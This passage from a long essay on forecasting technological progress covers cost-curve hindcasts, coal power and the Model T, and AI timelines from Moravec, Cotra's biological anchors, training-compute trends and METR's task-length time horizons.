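The lack of technologies that failed completely is a bigger gap. The database comes mostly from cost curves that earlier researchers had published, and a product that disappeared after a few years would rarely leave ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much for any technology in their data. Lafond and colleagues required production to be growing, and acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased. Farmer and Lafond checked their results by removing a random half of the technologies, which changed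 little. This shows that no small group of technologies drives the results, but the check cannot detect a bias that all of them share.

Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they stop just before the oil shock of 1973. The three studies overlap so heavily that they count as one large test rather than three separate confirmations. All of them draw on the same database, and the physicist J. Doyne Farmer is an author of each.

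### Coal power and the Model T

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) warn in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that any mathematical description of a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially.

McNerney and colleagues give the example of the Ford Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well until Ford stopped making it in the late 1920s. Ford's next cars performed better and cost more. Extending the trend in cost per car would have given the wrong price for a new Ford, although a measure that allowed for performance might have shown a smaller break. McNerney and colleagues conclude that extrapolation may work only while the standards a product has to meet stay the same.

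Coal power is a longer and more troubling example. In the United States, the cost of building a coal plant, per kilowatt of capacity, fell by about 80% between 1908 and 1970, or roughly 2.5% a year. A forecaster in 1970 had more than sixty years of data, far more than most of the hindcasts used. Extending the trend would have predicted a further fall of almost 40% by 1989. Instead the cost doubled, to more than three times the forecast.

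New laws required plants to control their pollution, which changed them so much that McNerney and colleagues say the later plants were not really the same product. The pollution-control equipment explains only part of the increase in cost. One study they cite estimates that sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Plants also became smaller and took longer to build, and researchers still only partly understand why costs rose so much. A forecaster who watched only for new devices would have missed this change, because no new way of generating electricity caused it.

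Breaking the total cost into parts would have given some warning. The cost of a unit of coal-fired electricity fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, and more than half of that came from converting more of the coal's energy into electricity. The earliest plants converted less than 3%. By the 1960s the average was about a third, and the designs in use had a theoretical limit of around 46%, so another tenfold improvement was impossible. Moore used the same kind of reasoning in 1975, when he noticed that chip designers had nearly run out of wasted space to remove.

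The price of coal fluctuated for 130 years with no long-term trend. It mattered little while plants were inefficient and expensive, but as other costs fall, the total depends more on the price of coal. Any product with an ingredient whose price does not fall will eventually depart from its exponential trend, even if engineers keep improving everything else.

### Storage, bandwidth and computing speed

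To see what happens when one device replaces another, we need records that follow a function instead of a product. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six such records compiled by Koh and Magee in 2006. The records cover three functions, each measured once in physical terms and once relative to cost.

| Function | Successive devices |
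|---|---|
| Storing information | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Moving information | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
| Calculating | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

Five of the six data series go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only the points that set a new record for performance and tested whether a single exponential could describe them. They rejected it in all six cases. Growth was faster than exponential, with doubling times that shortened over the years.

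This counts against expecting one steady rate to persist across changes of technology. However, an early exponential trend would have forecast too little progress here, as it did in Nordhaus's record of computing per dollar, whereas critics usually worry that a pooled line will forecast too much.

Nagy and colleagues could not determine which curve should replace the exponential. They tried a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, like Stine's curve for travel speed; two exponentials joined at a break; and a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The three fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. After a penalty for extra parameters, the joined exponentials scored best on five of the six records, but only by small margins.

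That curve is a simple segmented fit, and Nagy and colleagues explain that it may forecast badly because a trend that has changed once can change again, and the fit can't be used to predict when. They also repeat Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell almost any story by choosing where the segments begin. To avoid this, they estimate the breaks from the data, and they do not claim that the breaks mark technological revolutions.

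These were fits to past data, not hindcasts. The records ended before the slowdown of the mid-2000s, which soon made shrinking doubling times a poor guide to computing per dollar. In a later paper, Farmer and Lafond suggest, based on such long records, that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of about 50 years or less.

### How wide the error range should be

The hindcasts support using a steady trend, with the error formula, for a product that is still changing in the usual ways. They give little support for using the same narrow range when a forecaster expects a new device, because the formula assumes that the drift stays the same. If the new rate could differ from the old one, and the plausible rates have a standard deviation of s, the variance needs another term:

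variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m) + s²τ².

Nordhaus's figures give a rough idea of s for computing. In the six periods from 1945 to 2006, computing per dollar grew at an average logarithmic rate of 47% a year, with a standard deviation across periods of about 19 percentage points. Some of that variation was unrelated to new devices, but a forecaster who doesn't know what comes next has to allow for all of it. If the yearly volatility is 24%, as it was for transistor prices, a ten-year forecast from 20 years of data looks like this.

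| Assumption | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays the same | 107-fold gain | 17-fold to 670-fold |
| The rate may change | 107-fold gain | 2-fold to 6,000-fold |

The extra term widens the range from a factor of 6 either way to a factor of nearly 60. A forecaster who expects the rate to change knows about as much about the new rate as someone with less than two years of data on it. The 20 years of earlier data still help set the central forecast, but they narrow the range much less.

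Even the wider range leaves out the one-time jump that a new device can bring. For a measure such as computing per dollar, that jump will usually be upwards, because buyers can keep the old device if the new one is worse value. The coal plants are an exception because the law stopped utilities from building the old kind. A forecaster should therefore widen the range above the central forecast when buyers are free to choose, and below it when new rules or standards may force them to switch.

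Data on the new technology narrows the range fairly quickly. With the same figures, five years of data would cut the uncertainty about its rate from 19 percentage points to about 9.

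## Dates for human-level AI drawn from computing power

The forecasts tested so far predicted only the quantity whose trend they extended. To predict a date for human-level AI from a trend in computing power, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing such an AI requires. Hardware trends cannot provide that number, so forecasters have usually estimated it from the human brain.

### Moravec's forecast of 1988

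In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued roughly as follows.

1. Scientists understand the computations of the retina better than those of any other part of the brain. Moravec estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the retina's work and scaled the figure up to the whole brain. His answer was about 10¹³ operations per second.
2. Computing power had grown at a regular rate for decades, and he found the arguments that it would soon stop unconvincing. If it continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.
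3. Once machines could compute as much as a brain, they could become as intelligent as people.

The two dates in the second step imply a ten-thousand-fold fall in price over about twenty years, or a halving every 18 months. At that pace, even if the brain did ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, his dates would be only five years later.

Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a scathing critique of such arguments, agrees that this part was almost exactly right and gives 2008 as the year the supercomputer arrived. Moravec may even have been too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine from 1,100 Apple desktop computers that passed 10¹³ operations per second and cost about $5 million. In 2017 Nvidia began selling a graphics card with a peak speed of 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second for $699, not including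 the rest of the computer. Computing power kept up with Moravec's projection as purpose-built supercomputers gave way to clusters of ordinary processors and then to GPUs.

### What Moravec predicted about AI

Readers disagree about the third step. In one of the imaginary conversations in Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec predicts "strong AI" for around 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, called this a misreading in the essay's comments. He quoted the sentence with the two hardware dates and took Moravec to mean that AI would transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error.

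Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, then looked through the book and found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer within 40 years (2028) and a suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 (2038). The essayist Gwern Branwen added that Moravec thought the research could properly begin only once hardware was cheap. Yudkowsky replied that this came from a 1998 text, and that Moravec might have quietly improved his argument after seeing ten more years go by. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a forecasting model, agrees with Yudkowsky on the date, saying that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 and in 1999 revised this to 2040. But it also calls the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good compared with what most people at the time would probably have said.

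Moravec's forecast was wrong if he meant 2010, but if he meant 2028 or 2038, it could still prove right and looks much more plausible than it did twenty years ago. On either reading, the hardware he said was needed arrived on time or early, but nobody knew how to use it to build a human-level AI.

One reason is that 10¹³ operations per second is an estimate of the computing needed to run a brain, and training a modern AI system takes far more computing than any single use of it. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ operations. Moravec's supercomputer would have needed more than 300 years to do that, and GPT-3 was still far from human level.

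### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to fill this gap in a long 2020 report. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Biological Anchors*, an earlier summary of the report, Alexander says such AI would probably have to be about as smart as people. Her method had five steps.

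1. Estimate how much computing the brain does per second.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a neural network of that size with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce this figure each year, because better algorithms let developers train the same system with less computing.
4. Estimate how much computing the largest AI project could buy each year, from the price of computing and the amount that companies would spend.
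5. Find the year in which the computing available reaches the computing required.

The second step is the most speculative, so Cotra used several "anchors" and took a weighted average. One was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Another was all the computing done by animal brains in evolutionary history, nearly all of it by tiny worms called nematodes. A third based the size of the network on the amount of information in the human genome. For the rest, Cotra assumed a brain-sized network that had to learn tasks lasting seconds, hours to weeks, or years. Longer tasks require far more computing because the network must run for longer each time before it gets feedback on how well it did.

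The rest is division on a logarithmic scale. If g is the yearly growth factor, then

years to wait = log(computing required ÷ computing available now) / log g,

where

g = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × algorithmic progress.

Effective compute is the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Chip makers produce the first and AI researchers the second, but the formula uses only their combined growth rate.

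Alexander gives the report's median date as 2053, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives it as 2050. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation and less of it to events. By February 2026, according to Alexander, most estimates in the debate ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

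### Which input was wrong

Alexander's retrospective draws on a comparison by John Crox, who checked Cotra's inputs against Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, which is impressive because few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much on data centres. She left out the length of training runs. Her large error was to assume that algorithms became 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure is 200%. At Epoch AI's rate, the computing needed for a given result halved about every eight months, whereas she had expected this to take more than two and a half years.

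Alexander roughly estimated that human-level AI would need 10¹² times as much computing power as GPT-3. Cotra expected that, in the long run, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and spending would double every two. The table simplifies her forecast by applying constant growth rates from 2020 onwards, although she expected spending to rise faster at first.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Date | Delay if the target is ten times higher |
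|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.4-fold | 2051 | 2.6 years |
| The same, with 200% algorithmic progress | 5.6-fold | 2036 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's rates for everything | 10.7-fold | 2032 | 1.0 year |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone moves the date 15 years earlier, and correcting the other parameters moves it another four. This supports Alexander's conclusion that one bad parameter caused most of the error.

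The last column shows why a tenfold error in the target matters less than a wrong growth rate. Task length still matters more than Alexander allows when he says that the choice hardly registers on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A year is about 30 million times as long as a second, and in Cotra's method the computing required rises in proportion, so at her growth rates choosing a year instead of a second delays the forecast date by almost twenty years. The choice made little difference to the median because the two extremes lay on either side of the most plausible anchor and roughly cancelled out, which Alexander admits may have been luck.

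Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a single study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, had retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less, which meant that the computing required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody had yet built. Of the model's four main components, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

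Even the unadjusted 68% would have moved the date in the first row only to 2044. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching the AlexNet of 2012 was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the large reductions in computation, while systems at the frontier had more room to improve. Cotra's mistake resembles applying one technology's rate of improvement to another. She had one measured trend, from an older and easier task, and used it for a new one because there was nothing better.

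### A second candidate for the error

Algorithmic progress may not be the full explanation. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a reader's objection to Cotra's estimate that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Cotra based the estimate on comparisons of natural and artificial devices, such as kidneys and dialysis machines or leaves and solar panels, and on the energy efficiency of an Nvidia chip. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, argues that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have led to much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

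This is a serious problem for a model that adds algorithmic progress from the date of writing. At 30% a year, algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years. If someone had written the report in 2000 with the same figure of 300 and then applied twenty years of progress, the estimate of computing required in 2020 would have been 190 times lower than Cotra's. Even if the growth rate were exactly right, the two reports would disagree about when enough computing would be available. Alexander found the point new and asked whether everyone had missed it.

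The recalculated forecasts also depend on how much computing full automation is assumed to require. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox changed two inputs to get that date. Faster growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. He also cut the computing required for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the systems of 2024 could already do a small percentage of AI researchers' tasks. That cut may well be right, but it makes the new date partly dependent on a judgement about 2024 systems that nobody could have made in 2020.

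Cotra's range was also too narrow. Her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that she used a single value for each growth rate when she should have used a range that changes over time. The hindcasts on other technologies support his criticism, since most of the uncertainty in a long forecast comes from uncertainty about the rate.

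Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, called the whole model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Over thirty years, the model does depend on chips that nobody can yet describe, so it relies on a single trend line drawn across different technologies. So far nobody has been able to test that part, because spending has grown and algorithms have improved much faster than anyone expected hardware to.

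### Training compute before and after deep learning

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute, or total number of operations used in training, of 123 notable systems going back to the 1950s. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with Moore's law. It then began to double roughly every six months as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over the field.

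A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 would have expected about 150-fold growth by 2022, while the new rate gives about 17-million-fold. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of around 100,000, a far larger error than any produced by pooled trend lines for computing per dollar over a similar period.

Companies and laboratories paid for larger training runs because deep networks kept improving as they grew, while earlier methods had gained little from much larger runs. Better chips did not cause the increase. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, computing per dollar on GPUs doubled every two to four years, slower than before.

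The first widely read measurement of the new trend overestimated its growth rate. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown 300,000-fold. The series began with AlexNet and ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. If the trend had continued until GPT-3 came out two and a half years later, the largest run would have used about 500 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 used only about twice as much. Sevilla and colleagues later treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier.

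In 2018, Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* argued that the trend could not last. It argued that rising budgets were driving the trend, since the price of computing fell far too slowly to explain it, and that those budgets would run out within about ten years. A doubling every 3.4 months is an 11.5-fold increase each year. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 1.4-fold a year, so spending has to grow 8-fold. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million to over $300 billion in five years. Like Moore in 1975, Carey got a better forecast by splitting a trend into its sources and asking which of them could continue.

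The six-month doubling has lasted much better. Epoch AI now puts the growth of training compute for frontier models at four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months, which is nearly the same as Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after 2010. (The comparison Alexander uses has a slightly lower figure, 3.6 times a year.) But most of this growth also comes from spending, and there is a limit to what anyone can pay. If spending on the largest run has to triple each year, a $100 million run becomes a $24 billion run in five years and a $6 trillion run in ten.

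### Yudkowsky's objection

Better inputs would not have satisfied Yudkowsky, who thinks the method is wrong in principle. In his account, the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing is available;
- how much researchers know about intelligence and algorithms;
- how much computing an AI requires, given what they know.

Forecasters can chart the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and he says we know almost nothing about the third. If any one of them is unknown, the predicted date is unreliable.

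A computer could do the brain's job in a different way, so the brain does not settle the third question. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, and some jobs take far fewer operations that way. Yudkowsky is confident that people who understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computing than the brain uses, though someone who didn't understand it might need vastly more.

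He compares computing power with electrical power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power so differently that the figure for one doesn't predict the figure for the other. He thinks the same holds for operations per second, and that each new method of building AI changes the number required by a factor nobody knows in advance.

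In the comments on his essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, argued that computing deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. Computing had grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of people working on AI by only a few. He added that much of the progress in software also came from more computing, which let researchers run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, replied that algorithms can change even when the supply of researchers is steady. She asked whether the older method of searching through possible moves could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on any reasonable amount of hardware.

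Another commenter, Mark Xu, proposed a way to reconcile them. He suggested that extra computing improves each algorithm within some range, beyond which returns diminish steeply, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. Performance would then follow a series of stacked S-curves when plotted against computing instead of time, and the combined record can look smooth even though no single algorithm would have produced it.

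Christiano described chess experiments that compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a much later program, Stockfish 8. Winning the 1995 championship would have taken about 50 times less spending on computing with the later software, and well over 1,000 times less with the old software on later hardware. Hardware therefore looks far more important for reaching the 1995 standard, but software looks more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old program hardly benefits from so much extra computing.

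### Christiano's reply and the rejoinder

Christiano accepts that new methods replace old ones, but claims that measured results usually change smoothly when they do. When a goal is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches, and in fields with a lot of money most progress comes in small steps. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs years of work to catch up, just as there were many bad cars before there were good ones. An attentive forecaster can then see the new method's results approaching the old one's before they overtake them. Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on problems that people care about. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different in twenty years, but rather unlikely that it would in five.

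Branwen objected with the example of horses. Breeders had made them faster for more than a century, but an investor who trusted that trend would have lost his money when cars replaced horses, even if horses had kept getting faster. Christiano could answer that the speed of travel by road is the better measure, and that it changed more gradually. Kosoy's rejoinder applies to this answer. If a small group invented some "Technology X" that led quickly to human-level AI, a defender of smooth trends could say afterwards that the rule about crowded fields did not cover it, because AI in general was a crowded field but Technology X was not. After almost any surprise, someone can find a quantity that grew steadily throughout, or a category in which the surprise was normal.

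Kosoy did not expect new ideas to produce sudden leaps in performance either. She thought they more often change the rate of improvement, because the first version of an idea is usually only slightly better than what already exists. She and Christiano therefore disagree less than the argument might suggest, mainly over how often that rate changes and by how much.

### How the arguments fit the record

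Moravec's forecast is Yudkowsky's best example. The hardware came but human-level AI did not, because researchers lacked the methods. Cotra's forecast also failed because of her estimate of what researchers would learn, not because of hardware. But her date was too late, and uncertainty about the future is no reason to expect an error in that direction. Yudkowsky separately argued that the date was too late because, if the existing approach would not succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find another one first. As Alexander notes, the existing approach succeeded sooner, so Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but no new approach was needed.

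Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that a trend in computing power cannot be used to date human-level AI at all, has held up less well. Since 2020, AI systems have improved largely because their developers used more computing power, and Epoch AI has been able to express better algorithms as a multiplier on it. Alexander regards this as a success for Cotra's approach, and sees no change of method since then big enough to count as the upheaval Yudkowsky expected. Reasoning models are harder to fit into this account, because they gain ability by using more computing power when they answer a question. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 (2025) with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a trend in training compute alone would not have predicted the improvement. Reasoning models were a smaller surprise than Yudkowsky had in mind, but they were the kind he described, a new method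 that uses computing power at a different stage.

Christiano's view fits the level of performance better than the rate of growth. Deep learning began as a weak competitor to other methods, and training compute shows no single leap in 2010 that dwarfs everything before it. But the doubling time of training compute fell from 20 months to six, and nobody could have predicted the new rate by extending the old trend. The change was also hard to see at first. After two years, training compute on the new trend would have been only seven times higher than on the old one, and notable systems from the same year often differ by more than that. OpenAI's estimate, published eight years after the change, still gave a doubling time that was much too short.

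Kosoy's reply is strong against the claim that trends continued smoothly through the arrival of deep learning. In 2009 a forecaster could have chosen computing per dollar, training compute or accuracy at some task, and only hindsight shows which of them would continue. The reply is weaker against trends that people chose in advance. Cotra named effective compute in 2020, and it has kept growing exponentially, though much faster than she assumed. The six-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022 has since continued at nearly the same rate.

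## The length of tasks AI can complete, before and after reasoning models

Training compute measures what goes into an AI system rather than what the system can do. The best-known chart of what AI can do comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It plots the length of the software tasks a model can complete against the model's release date, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. The early points are base models and chatbots built on them, and the recent ones are reasoning models, so a line through all of them is a pooled line. METR first published the chart in March 2025, a few months after reasoning models appeared, and models released since then provide a test of its trend.

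### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked as follows.

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. They had skilled people do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated one.
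3. They gave each AI model the same tasks, about eight times each, along with software that let most of the models run commands on a computer.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the chance is 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. They plotted the horizons by release date on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line.

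| Time a person needs | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact in Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster |

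The curve in step 4 is logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are simply h to t. A model with a one-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task. This is close to how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved. An early version of the paper gives it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15.

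A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. When AI models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

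In an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the host Daniel Filan questioned human working time as a measure of difficulty. He pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do it about as quickly as other people multiply two-digit numbers, although the equation seems harder. Rein, one of the paper's authors, replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. AI models could already answer science questions at roughly PhD level, yet they often failed at jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight. He thought task length came closer to the number of actions a job requires, though he called this an open question.

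### Three doubling times

The time horizon of AI models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace. If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

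OpenAI's o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, which was an early sign that the slope had changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks and found much faster growth in recent years.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (original estimates for the oldest three models) |
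| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year if it doubles every 207 days, 7-fold at 131 days and 17-fold at 89.

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and says it had no strict rule for selecting them. But the doubling time also shortens down each column, where the tasks stay the same.

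### One line through base models and reasoning models

A combative post from 2025, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, argued that METR's chart conflates two technologies. Because GPT-4o did little better than GPT-4, the post concluded that the horizon of base models had stopped growing in 2023 at a few minutes. Reasoning models got further by using search, which takes more computing power for each answer. Chess and Go programs also use search, and had long beaten people at games that last for hours. Adding them at the top left of the chart would flatten the line.

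The author conceded that there were principled reasons to leave out game-playing programs, which are far less general and don't write software, but objected that the slope depended on someone's choice of what to include. The author felt less sure of this objection than of the other two, which were that the line had few points and that it did not predict human-level AI by 2030.

A reader made a similar complaint in an online discussion of METR's paper and explained the chart differently. The reader argued that language models had got better at short tasks, but that their horizon had probably not been doubling every seven months. The reader added that companies had put enormous effort and computing power into longer tasks after 2024, with modest success, and that it was unclear whether anyone had another good idea. Someone replied that no chart could be accurate by this standard, because every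 model differs somewhat from the last. In this view, reasoning models were simply the next step.

That reply is too broad. It would also justify treating a switch from steel to carbon fibre as just another new grade of steel, because each new grade differs from the last. A forecast depends on whether a particular difference changes the slope of the trend.

The claim that base models had stalled was also doubtful. A commenter on the post pointed to two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models but had horizons of 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks in March 2023. An increase to 28 minutes by October 2024 means the horizon of models without extended reasoning doubled about every eight months, only a little slower than the long-run trend.

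*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* originally suggested that AI programmers as good as the best people might be too expensive to run in large numbers, because they would need so much computing power for each answer. The post withdrew this point early on, after a commenter observed that developers can use an expensive model's reasoning to train a cheaper one. A note added at the top in 2026 reads "It looks like I was wrong!" but doesn't specify which claims were wrong, so we can't treat it as a retraction of the objection about mixing technologies.

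### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

The best evidence on whether the slope changed is the comparison of curves by Epoch AI from April 2026, which found acceleration on three measures out of four. The measures, with data mostly from 2023 onwards, were:

- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks;
- an index based on several mathematics benchmarks;
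- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted a single straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for all the others), and six other curves to each measure. Most of the six steepened over time in different ways.

They scored all eight curves with hindcasts, the first of which, for METR's data, used the models released up to January 2024. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that more frequent releases did not look like faster progress, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

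The pair of lines predicted best across the first three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. Models taking that benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a change.

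Several steepening curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. It also warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and let models use more computing power on each problem. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

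In January 2024, no forecaster could have fitted separate lines to reasoning models and the models before them, because only the earlier group existed. As with the first carbon fibre, the segmented fit became useful only once there were a few data points for the second line.

Part of the jump in time horizons may come from METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had one of about 40, so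 the change to reasoning models happened largely within this easier range. But the uneven difficulty cannot explain the whole jump, because Epoch AI found the same pattern in two measures that do not use human working times.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself. METR's logistic formula does not use release dates, so it could just as easily produce horizons that level off, though some critics had suspected that it more or less guarantees exponential growth.

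### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

We can test the pooled line on the year after METR published it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The three doubling times give these predictions from a starting horizon of 60 minutes.

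| Doubling time | Doublings in 346 days | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (models since 2019) | 1.7 | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 2.6 | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 3.9 | 14.8 hours |
| Measured | 3.6 | about 12 hours |

The measured gain corresponds to a doubling every 97 days. The long-run trend line was too low by a factor of almost four, and the line with an 89-day doubling time was too high by about a quarter.

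METR fitted the 89-day line partly to models that came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it was not a true forecast. The early version of the 2025 paper comes closest to a forecast from recent data, giving a doubling time of 104 days for the models of 2024. That rate would have predicted 10 hours, very close to the result. But Kwa and colleagues thought they had too few models from 2024 for a sound extrapolation, and they based their headline forecast on the longer record.

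The two horizons are also not strictly comparable, because METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting on 3 March 2026. The 60-minute figure is from before the correction and the 12-hour figure is from after it. GPT-5's horizon was 3.6 hours in METR's January table and 3 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which was written a month after the correction. This comparison gives a rough idea of the correction's effect, and a change of that size could not account for a fourfold miss.

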